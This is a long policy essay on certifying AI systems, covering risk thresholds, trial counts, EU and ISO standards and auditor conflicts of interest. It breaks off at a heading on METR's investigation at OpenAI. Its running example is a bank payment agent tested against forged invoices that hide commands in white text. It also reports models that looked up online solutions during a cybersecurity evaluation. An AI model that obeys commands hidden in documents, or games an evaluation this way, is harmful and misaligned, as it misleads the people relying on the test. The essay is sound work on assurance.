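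Levy and Perl take a limit from aviation of one failure in a billion operating hours and apply it to a car's automatic emergency brake, which has to recognise pedestrians. They divide the limit among three causes of failure (glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor) and weight each by how often it occurs. If the lens were scratched for 1% of driving time, for instance, the brake would be allowed to fail 100 times as often during that time as it would from a cause that was always present and had the same share of the limit. The example is a proof of concept, and they report no measured failure rates.

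Probably no one could run this test at that limit. To get Hoeffding's margin down to one in a billion with 99% confidence, the developer would need ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) pictures, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million pictures a second, that would take about 73,000 years. The simpler rule of allowing no failures would still need about 4.6 billion independent trials. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

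The example's threshold also limits failures per hour, while the test measures failures per picture. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if one misread picture could stop the brake from working, the network could misread only about one picture in 10¹⁴. If the brake failed only after ten misread pictures in a row, the limit per picture could be far looser. The proposal doesn't assign anyone to convert the hourly limit into a limit per picture. The test also starts with pictures that the network classifies correctly, so it doesn't count pedestrians whom the network misses in perfect conditions.

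The method transfers poorly to general-purpose models. An authority can specify how much glare a camera must cope with, but it can't list everything that people might ask a language model to do. A small change to a picture of a pedestrian usually doesn't affect what it shows, but adding the word "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning. Levy and Perl report that when language models are given text with random typing errors, the scores often don't follow a bell curve, and the formal guarantee no longer holds. In one such test, the estimate was still close, at 94.44% against a true figure of 94.61%, but that difference of 0.17 percentage points is 170 times the banking regulator's limit. The method also excludes malicious attacks, which are what the regulator is worried about.

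When the scores don't fit, Levy and Perl suggest choosing a nearby set of conditions in which they do, such as replacing words with similar ones instead of adding typing errors. They want the certificate to state what it no longer covers. But the bank's customers will still make typing errors, and the test would now determine which conditions the certificate covers. The proposal's first stage is more useful because it requires an authority to publish a number before anyone sees a result.

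### How thresholds and tests come apart

If the threshold is vague, the tester ends up making policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework at the time a score of 25% for defining its thresholds in numbers. One threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain, for example, chemical or nuclear weapons. Suppose students in a trial complete 20% of the steps without the model and 30% with it. The tester has to decide whether that difference is significant, although nobody gave them authority to decide how much help with weapons is too much. Another threshold, for AI that speeds up AI development, was fairly precise, but the framework didn't explain how Anthropic would measure it.

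The choice of baseline can matter as much as the size of the threshold. Jackson and colleagues point out that many frameworks compare a new model with earlier AI rather than with what people could do without AI. If a developer accepts any increase in attackers' success below 15%, and each of ten successive models raises it by 10% over the previous one, no model crosses the threshold, but attackers' success rises by about 160% in total. Many thresholds also don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert, so a tester could recruit novices and report a reassuring result that wouldn't hold for experts.

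If no test can measure the threshold, people tend to replace it with something they can measure. For example, nobody can directly measure how dangerous a future model will be, and Pachocki proposes limiting models by perplexity instead, a measure of how well they predict text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out a practical problem with this measure, since Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 105. One divides the passage into 130 pieces and the other into 150, so their average losses are 0.81 and 0.70. Pachocki expects transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, so only the second model would appear to have reached that range. Dividing the total loss by the number of words instead would fix this particular distortion.

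Sometimes the party that designs the test also loosens the threshold. EU law limited nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars to 80 milligrams per kilometre. The European Commission later designed a road test, because laboratory tests did not reflect pollution in real driving and some manufacturers might rig their software. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Press Release No 198/18* (2018), the Commission set the limit for that test at 168 milligrams for a transitional period and 120 afterwards, to allow for statistical and technical uncertainty. A car that emitted 150 milligrams, nearly twice the legal limit, could have passed during the transitional period.

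The court held that the Commission had no power to change the limit, and that such a large difference made it impossible to know whether a car complied. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 2/22* (2022) reports that a higher court set this judgment aside because the rules did not directly concern the cities that had sued. Measurement error was still a real problem, and someone had to decide who would get the benefit of the doubt. The Commission gave it to carmakers, while the bank's test gives it to customers by requiring the agent to show that it is below the limit.

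Developers also optimise for a test they know. If every forged invoice in the bank's test hides its command in white text, the vendor can add a filter that deletes white text and pass without making the agent any better at recognising fraud. A fraudster could then get past the filter by using pale grey text. A vendor can also retake the test until the agent passes. An agent that fails one trial in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the 2,995-trial test, so it has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. If the certificate reports only the last attempt, readers can't tell that the agent failed the earlier ones.

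It may be nobody's job to check that a pass means what people think it means. In 2017, fire spread over the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. A public inquiry later criticised the way wall systems were classified using large-scale fire tests. *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Final Report*, a summary by the law firm CMS, notes that a wall system could meet the classification and still let fire spread in a way that broke the building rules. Construction Briefing reports that the inquiry found building rules, product rules, product testing and building control were handled by different departments and other bodies. Each could do its own job without checking whether a wall system that passed the test also met the building rules.

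### A specification that both parties sign

The cheapest remedy is to write down how the test result relates to the threshold before testing starts. For the bank's agent, the document could fit on a page:

| Item | What it might specify | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Money goes to an account the customer didn't choose | Regulator |
| Limit | An average of one a year | Regulator |
| Exposure | 100,000 hostile attempts a year | Bank |
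| Failure rate | 1 in 100,000 attempts | Regulator and tester together |
| Confidence | 95% | Regulator |
| Trials | 299,572, with no failures | Tester |
| Conditions | Types of attack, languages, tools and payment limits | Bank and tester |
| Retest | If the agent changes or attempts double | Regulator and tester together |

The regulator would sign to confirm that a pass is good enough, and the tester would sign to confirm that the test can establish a pass. In the opening example, the tester couldn't have signed without noticing that 2,995 trials were too few. The regulator might also notice that an average of one payment a year leaves a 26% chance of two or more in any given year, and decide whether it meant to allow that.

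The regulator should set the confidence level because it determines how often an unsafe system is approved. Testers usually choose 95% by convention. Kaur instead derives the standard from how much worse it is to approve an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. If approving an unsafe system is 100 times worse, and the regulator initially considers failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 equally likely, the tester needs 9,204 trials without a failure to tell the two rates apart, compared with 2,995 under the usual convention.

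The parties should also agree on what happens when the evidence is too weak to decide. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". In its example, an agent has to succeed at least 85% of the time, but after 50 trials the tester can be confident only that it succeeds at least 78.9% of the time. With only two verdicts, someone would have to call that a pass or a fail. If the result is inconclusive, the specification should require the tester to run more trials and report every earlier attempt.

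The test also has to allow for scoring mistakes. Software can check where a payment went, but a tester might use an AI judge to decide whether the agent misled a customer. In a test of 2,995 trials with no failures allowed, a judge that wrongly flags one good response in 1,000 would fail a perfect agent 95% of the time. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes having people label a small sample to measure the judge's errors, then adjusting the pass mark for the larger test.

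### Pilot tests before the threshold is fixed

A regulator that has never seen the test run may set a threshold that nobody can check. Singapore has tried testing first. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation and its parent, a government agency, launched the pilot in February 2025, partly to inform future testing standards. The firms had to test whole applications that were in use or intended for use, not just the models. A successor, the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), has run since July 2025.

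In the bank's case, a pilot might show that 299,572 realistic trials are unaffordable. The regulator and the tester could then look for another way to meet the same limit. If customers must approve every first payment to a new account, and they catch 90% of the fraudulent ones, the agent can fail ten times as often and the tester needs only 29,956 clean trials. Neither party could safely make that change alone, since the tester can't add a safeguard and the regulator wouldn't know how many trials it saves. They would also have to test how well customers catch fraud, because a forgery that fools the agent may be unusually good at fooling people.

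The regulator may lower its standard to whatever the pilot agents achieved. It can reduce that risk by publishing, before the pilot, how much harm it considers tolerable, and using the results only to settle the failure rate, the safeguards and the test. Regulators may still reach different answers from the same evidence. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), cites joint AI testing by Japan and the UK as an example of how countries' different risk thresholds can affect such work.

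### Secret test items

Keeping a test secret makes it harder to train a model for it, and also prevents the model from looking up the answers. When CAISI reviewed records of a cybersecurity test with 40 tasks, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet in three cases and OpenAI's o3 in one. A tester who counted those as successes would have overestimated the models' skill.

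Keeping the test items secret doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing, and it can hide the mistake from the people who set the threshold. The regulator should therefore be able to inspect the items even if the vendor can't. The tester can publish the types of attack, the scoring rules and a few examples. It can also replace items regularly, since the vendor learns something about them from every test. The bank still needs people to devise new attacks against this particular agent, because fraudsters won't limit themselves to the tester's collection.

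### Someone responsible for the link

A specification that was right when both parties signed it can become wrong within six months. Suppose the bank discovers three unauthorised payments in the first month. If the agent met its limit and the number of attempts was as expected, the chance of that would be about 1 in 11,000. Either the agent fails more often than the test indicated, or fraudsters are sending far more invoices than the bank predicted. The tester can investigate the first explanation and the bank the second, but somebody has to notice the discrepancy, ask both of them about it and suspend the certificate if necessary.

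After the Grenfell Tower fire, the inquiry recommended bringing these functions under a single construction regulator, which would also assess products and issue certificates. In its *Progress report*, the UK government accepts the single regulator in principle but keeps testing and certification out of it, because including them "would create a new conflict of interest". It proposes stronger oversight of the firms that do this work, including licences. It also accepts in principle that manufacturers should give the regulator a product's full testing history, which would show whether a manufacturer had kept retesting a product until it passed.

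The same arrangement could work for the bank. The banking regulator would be responsible for the link between its limit and the test, but someone else would run the test, so the regulator would not have to defend a poor test of its own. It would need a few people who can check the calculations, and regular incident figures from the bank. In a voluntary scheme, the scheme owner is the obvious choice for this role. If it also runs the tests, as AIUC does, the bank should ask who would tell it that a certified agent was exceeding its limit.

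## Who writes the standards, and can they keep up with the models?

A one-page specification can define how to test one bank's payment agent. If a hundred banks buy such agents, someone has to write the limit and the test into a standard so that assessors who have never met can do the same work. Most formal standards are written by committees of outside experts, who typically cover their own costs.

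### How experts write a European standard

The EU's AI Act requires people to be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, for example, but leaves the technical details to standards. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write them. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, does the drafting. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission describes the process:

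1. The Commission sends a request that lists the subjects to cover.
2. Experts in JTC 21's working groups draft the text.
3. Anyone may comment on the draft during a public enquiry.
4. National standards bodies vote on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

A provider that follows a standard cited in this way gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat the provider as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may comply by other means, but Goodman (2023) notes in *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box* that following the standard is the easiest and safest route.

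Experts join through a national body, such as Germany's DIN or France's AFNOR, and usually pay it a membership fee. Each national body has an AI committee that agrees on the delegation's position. In the working groups, experts speak only for themselves and their employers. The groups decide by consensus, so it helps to have several allies.

A company with offices in several countries can join several national standards bodies. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an unnamed expert who recalls people from seven countries making very similar points. This looked like consensus until the expert realised that "they all have the same line manager". An official on one national committee said that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the text. They often start from a company's internal policy,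 because somebody has to supply a first draft.

If the bank's vendor has 30 employees, it can hardly spare an engineer for years of meetings. The EU therefore pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. Their average annual grants range from €366,000 to €1.65 million and have to cover their work on standards for every subject, not just AI. None of the four can vote, but they have some influence. Small Business Standards, for instance, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

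### How much of the committee comes from industry?

JTC 21 doesn't publish a membership list. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 apparent members. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 16% came from universities and think tanks, and 9% from civil society.

In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission put the membership at more than 200 and agreed that industry was in the majority. But a year later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" came to more than half in a survey JTC 21 had conducted of its experts from March 2025.

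Both counts could be accurate. If the survey classed consultants as independents, that alone could explain the difference, because companies other than consultancies make up only 38% of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample. The survey results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how the survey classified people or how many answered. Consultants also don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent.

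Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards organisations to be more open. The Commission had argued that companies are the main users of the standards and have expertise the committee needs. The Commission's usual conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would have excluded every company that provides AI systems.

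JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups. He also said that many participants prefer best-practice standards to enforceable requirements. That preference may matter more than how many people each side sends, since a vague standard is easier for a company to meet.

Some of the vagueness comes from the standards writers themselves. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) report in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* that standards writers were reluctant to set acceptable levels of risk to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Consumer and digital-rights groups agreed that such decisions belong in the democratic process. A payments standard written this way might require the vendor to choose and record a limit on misdirected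 payments, and the vendor could choose one in 100.

Public authorities can be much more precise. Pouget and Zuhdi describe a Commission specification for tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. It sets the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts administer the test, what they must record and the minimum score.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

International standards take a similar route through national bodies, and the rules for checking the certifiers can take years longer. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, shows how long the gap can be:

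| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, publish ISO/IEC 42001 |
| 2025 | They publish ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for bodies that certify organisations to it |
| September 2025 | Seven certification bodies are close to UK accreditation, and 12 more have applied |
| January 2026 | The UK Accreditation Service accredits the first, the British Standards Institution (BSI) |

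British buyers waited 25 months for UKAS, the national accreditation body, to approve a certifier, although an American body had accredited the certifier DEKRA in 2025. Mark Thirwell of BSI warned of a "wild west" of unchecked auditors, according to City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard*. BSI sells certification and benefits from rules that keep out careless rivals. But the delay was also reasonable, because UKAS watches a certifier carry out real audits before approving it, and it was doing so in Britain, the United States, China and India.

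The certificate confirms that a company has assigned responsibility for AI, assesses risks, documents decisions, monitors performance and responds to problems. OpenAI and Anthropic both have one. CEPA, a think tank, points out that the certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. Large technology companies have obtained certificates that cover only parts of their AI operations, so the bank should check that the vendor's certificate covers the team that built its agent.

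Another limitation is the kind of risk the standard covers. The Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. Suppose a late launch would cost the vendor $2 million, while forged invoices would cost the bank's customers $3 million and the vendor nothing. A vendor that considered only its own losses would launch on time, and its risk assessment could still be thorough and well documented. The Commission ruled that the standard could not be used to show compliance with the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system.

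### Why the European standards ran late

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service.

A dispute about ISO/IEC 42001 caused much of the delay. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies had pushed to adopt it as the European standard. The committee eventually agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary, but by then the dispute had delayed the work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that companies were stalling on purpose, but the evidence is thin, and a company that already followed the international standard would have had an honest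 reason to want a single standard.

About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found other faults in their level of detail, their scope and the way they fitted together. Pouget and Zuhdi had expected difficulties of this kind. Engineers can check ordinary software piece by piece, but they mostly have to judge a machine-learning system by testing its behaviour, and there was little agreement on how to test it. The Commission's research centre had rated the maturity and detail of eight promising AI standards as middling or poor in every case.

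In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to develop standards faster. A small group would finish the delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry would skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments on such a draft would have to wait for the next version. This is a drawback, because the enquiry is one of the few chances people outside the committee have to change the text. If a consumer group spotted a loophole, companies could use it until the revision came out.

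The first of the standards, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 and covers the provider's quality management system. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, gives 14 October as the date it took legal effect. A provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that it "changes everything". In late October, standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still in development, and the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, such as the one the bank's agent runs on.

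### How far the missing standards caused the postponement

By then, legislators had postponed the rules that the standards were supposed to support. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It moved the rules for listed uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also moved the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

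The missing standards were a major cause of this delay, but not the only one. In the recitals to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators also blamed the late creation of national authorities and conformity assessment frameworks. The Parliament's research service calls the standards "one of the reasons". Neither source ranks the causes, so we can't tell from them how many of the 16 extra months for listed uses were due to the standards.

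The rules could legally have applied without standards, since providers may show compliance in other ways. But that would have been expensive and risky for small companies, which would have had to guess what authorities would accept. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) estimates that companies need at least 12 months to put the standards into practice. Kilian runs a company that tests AI and may have an interest in the estimate, but even six months would have made August 2026 too early, since the only finished standard was a few weeks old. That would have been true even if national authorities had been ready on time.

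The new date may also be too early. To give companies 12 months before December 2027, the remaining standards had to be ready by 2 December 2026. The Commission also has to review each one, which took about three months for EN 18286. It can write its own "common specifications" if the standards are inadequate, but said in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so.

### Standards take years, models take weeks

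| Process | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the Commission's request to the first AI Act standard with legal effect | 41 months |
| From the publication of ISO/IEC 42001 to the first UK accreditation | 25 months |
| From one update of AIUC-1, the private scheme for AI agents, to the next | 3 months |
| Release of four Google DeepMind models in autumn 2026 | 7 weeks |

These times are for very different kinds of work, and the slow pace of formal standards is a much bigger problem for tests than for management rules. A test made of forged invoices might go out of date when Google releases a new model, because that model may detect the old forgeries but miss different ones. A rule that someone must approve each new model before customers use it would still apply.

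Suppose an assessor certifies the bank's agent on 1 January, and the vendor switches to a new underlying model on 1 May and again on 1 September. With annual testing, the certificate describes the agent in use for only four months of the year. If the certified version pays one in 100,000 forged invoices and both replacements pay one in 10,000, a bank that receives 100,000 forgeries a year should expect about seven unauthorised payments, compared with the regulator's limit of one in the earlier example.

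| When the agent is tested | Full tests a year | Months with an untested model |
|---|---|---|
| Every January | 1 | 8 |
| Every quarter | 4 | 3 |
| Every January and before each change of model | 3 | 0 |

Testing before each change protects the bank better than quarterly testing and requires one fewer test. But it becomes very expensive if the model changes often. The full fraud test in the earlier example cost about $150,000, so a vendor that switched models every two weeks would spend about $3.9 million a year. The vendor would do better to stay on a tested version for several months, as long as the frontier developer keeps that version available and keeps fixing its security flaws.

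After each small change, such as rewording the agent's instructions, the vendor could repeat the earlier example's cheaper test of 2,995 forged invoices for about $1,500. An agent ten times worse than the regulator's limit would usually pass, so the vendor can use this test to reject a bad change but not to renew the certificate.

The scheme owner could specify in advance which events require which tests:

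| Event | Possible response |
|---|---|
| The underlying model changes | Full test before customers use the agent |
| The vendor rewords instructions or adjusts a filter | Short test, then a full test if the agent pays any forgery |
| The agent gets a new tool or a higher payment limit | Full test of the affected functions |
| Someone publishes a new kind of attack | Try the attack on the certified version within days |
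| Nothing changes for a year | Full test with new forgeries, because fraudsters will have changed their methods |

These triggers only work if the assessor learns about the event. A frontier developer may alter a model without changing its name, so the vendor's contract should require notice of changes and let the bank stay on the old version while it tests the new one. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate helps because it can remain valid when the model changes and gives the bank some evidence that the vendor has a procedure for managing changes.

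### Competing schemes

Several schemes may cover the same AI product. CEPA expects companies to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001, which customers around the world recognise, and the European standard, which helps them comply with the AI Act. Large companies can afford the duplicated work, but small vendors may struggle to pay for two sets of consultants and auditors. For the bank's vendor, a third certificate for the agent itself would add to the cost.

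Competition between schemes can also lower standards. Suppose three schemes would each pass an unsafe agent 30% of the time, and their results are independent. A vendor that applied to all three would have a 66% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.7³), and could advertise that pass without mentioning the other results. A vendor that knew which scheme was easiest could apply to that one alone. The bank can protect itself by naming the scheme it wants before the vendor applies, or by asking about every assessment the vendor has started.

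Still, a single compulsory scheme would have drawbacks. If its owner overlooked a type of fraud, every certified agent could have the same weakness, and no rival would have a reason to point this out. Companies that sat on the committee could also write the rules to suit their own products.

Scheme owners sometimes publish cross-references, tables that match one scheme's requirements to another's. A vendor can use them to see which of its existing documents it can reuse. For instance, if both schemes require a list of the agent's tools, the vendor only needs to write the list once.

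But two requirements can have similar wording and still call for different evidence. Suppose two schemes both require tests for hidden commands in invoices, but one assessor tries 100 invoices and the other 3,000. If the agent pays none of them, the first assessor can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3% of the time, and the second that it fails less than about 0.1% of the time. A cross-reference table would show the requirements as equivalent. Such a table could also match the risk assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 to the one in the AI Act, even though the Commission found that they concern different risks.

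### Stable requirements and changeable tests

One way for standards to keep up with the models is to separate the parts that should last from those that will soon be out of date. Agarwal and Nene put requirements, assessment procedures and testing tools in separate layers. In a payments standard, for example, the main text could limit unauthorised payments to one in 100,000 hostile attempts, and an annex could list the attacks to try. The full committee might revise the main text every five years, while a small group of evaluation specialists and fraud investigators updated the annex every quarter.

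The small group could weaken the limit without changing the main text by choosing easier attacks. It should therefore be able to add attacks quickly but need the regulator's approval to remove any or to reduce the number of trials. It should also number each edition of the annex and keep the old ones. Otherwise, if an agent's score rose from 97% to 99%, the bank couldn't tell whether the agent had improved or the test had become easier.

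EU law makes this arrangement awkward. The Commission reviews a standard before citing it, and its checklist requires tests to be reproducible and to leave no room for arbitrary choices. If each quarterly annex needed a three-month review like the one for EN 18286, the next annex would be due by the time the Commission approved the previous one. The Commission could cite only the main text, but the presumption of conformity would then rest on a limit with no approved test. As a compromise, the Commission could review the procedure for choosing attacks once and then let the specialists change the attacks under that procedure.

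Frequent updates would also make it harder for countries to accept one another's assessments, a practice called mutual recognition. A French authority might accept that a tester in Singapore had competently tested an agent on 300,000 forged invoices, but still reject the agent because France allowed fewer failures. It could decide this without repeating the test if the report gave the number of trials and failures, the agent's version and the edition of the annex. If France had since added a new kind of forgery to its annex, the vendor would only need to pay for trials of that kind.

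## Who should choose, pay and check the assessors?

A French authority that accepts a Singapore tester's figures has to trust that the tester had no reason to improve them. Most testers do have one, because the company they examine is also their customer. For the bank's payment agent, the conflict builds up in five steps:

1. The vendor chooses the assessor, and can first ask several firms how strictly they interpret the rules.
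2. The vendor sets the scope, and may leave out transfers to new payees.
3. The vendor pays the fee.
4. The vendor reads the draft report and asks for changes.
5. The vendor decides whether to hire the same firm next year.

When vendors choose their assessors, certificates can become weak without anyone taking a bribe. Suppose nine out of ten honest firms count a fraudulent payment as a failure even if the bank recovers it within an hour, and the tenth doesn't. If vendors hire the tenth firm, their agents pass, and that firm takes work from the others until it issues most of the certificates.

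### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants had been required to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator.

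The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, although the existing rules sounded strict. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike them off for false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row. But plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

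The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
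- In the second year, auditors whose figures were closer to these re-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants under the ordinary rules, so the researchers could compare the two systems:

| Share of readings | Ordinary rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | About 85% | About 67% |
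| Within the legal limit, according to re-checks | About 56% | About 62% |
| Boiler dust just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Boiler dust just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the ordinary rules, auditors exaggerated compliance by 29 percentage points, and the new rules cut this by about 80%. The dust readings suggest that auditors chose false figures just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) because such a reading makes a plant look compliant but is less likely to attract the regulator's attention.

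Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The reform therefore changed how existing auditors behaved, rather than just attracting more honest ones. If a scheme owner responds to a false report by banning the firm that wrote it, the replacement firm has the same reason to please the client.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, a modest fall compared with the differences between plants. Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator was far more likely to penalize extreme pollution. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the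 limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was below one and a half times the limit. Plants had little reason to respond to an honest report unless the regulator was likely to act on it.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits. They tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors could simply keep the higher fees if nobody re-checked their work, and re-checks would be weaker if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency.

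### How far the result applies to AI

A scheme owner could re-check narrow tests such as the bank's. Suppose an assessor makes $30,000 a year from a vendor and falsely reports that its agent meets the regulator's limit of one failure in 100,000 attempts. The scheme owner re-checks one certificate in five with the short test of 2,995 forged invoices. If the agent actually fails once in 1,000 attempts, the test has a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, so the chance of exposure is 0.2 × 0.95, or 19%. Lying would stop being profitable if the assessor expected exposure to cost it more than $30,000 ÷ 0.19, or about $158,000.

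If the agent fails once in 10,000 attempts, which is ten times the limit, the short test finds a failure only 26% of the time, so the penalty would have to exceed about $580,000 to deter lying. Cheap re-checks are therefore better at deterring large lies than small ones. An agent exactly at the limit would also fail the short test about 3% of the time, so the scheme owner should run the full test before punishing anyone.

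Judgements are harder to re-check than measurements. Two competent, honest reviewers can disagree about a safety case, and a bonus for agreeing might encourage both to give conventional answers. Credit ratings are a closer comparison because they are also judgements. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. The client-pays conflict can therefore affect judgements as well as measurements, although this study didn't test a remedy.

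The supply of assessors also differs. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked on the Gujarat plants. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* attributes the strongest independent work on AI to a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. If only one of them has the right skills for an audit, random assignment can't change who does it. A new assessor may also need weeks to understand a frontier developer's systems, whereas a Gujarat auditor spent about three days a year at each plant. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

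About 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted no audit in a given year, even though the regulator could close them for it. The researchers found signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding audits under the ordinary rules. This problem could be worse in a voluntary AI scheme, since a vendor that expects to fail can legally skip the assessment. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and re-checkers might eventually have started colluding.

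### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators sometimes let a manufacturer's employees do part of the checking. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had authorised some Boeing employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing selected these employees and paid their salaries.

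In its final report in September 2020, the US House transportation committee described several cases in which these employees failed to give the FAA important safety information. Some raised concerns inside Boeing but didn't tell the FAA. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of these employees perceived potential "undue pressure". In an agreement filed with a federal court in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. As a result, the FAA's report on pilot training left out the software, and so did pilots' manuals.

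The division of work between the FAA and Boeing failed because the FAA needed Boeing's information to decide what to check itself. When Boeing played down MCAS, the FAA had less reason to examine it closely. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers' staff for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. Congress kept the system, but in December 2020 it passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the employees who do delegated work and penalises managers who interfere with them.

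The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that some people now propose embedding outside assessors within AI companies. These assessors would see far more than visitors do, but they could come under similar pressure if the company controlled their careers or what they told the regulator. The internal teams that the White House accord requires are even closer to Boeing's arrangement, because the AI company employs them.

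### PIP breast implants

Hundreds of thousands of women received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). European law required a notified body to approve the implants' design and PIP's quality system, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to do this. In March 2010, French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel.

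A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the court's February 2017 judgment, the firm visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. The patient argued that the firm would have learned that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone if it had checked the delivery notes and invoices.

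The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, but that they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a product might break the rules. A certifier that announces its visits and doesn't test the products is unlikely to find such evidence if the manufacturer is hiding it. TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's paperwork and procedures, but nobody had a routine duty to check that the implants on sale matched them. EU rules adopted later in 2017 require surprise audits of manufacturers like PIP at least once every five years, with tests of sample products.

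The bank's vendor could deceive an assessor in much the same way, by submitting an agent built on an expensive model and then selling one built on a cheaper model. To check for this, the assessor could buy the agent as an ordinary customer and send it forged invoices. The assessor could also ask to see the frontier developer's bills, which would show which model the vendor rented.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

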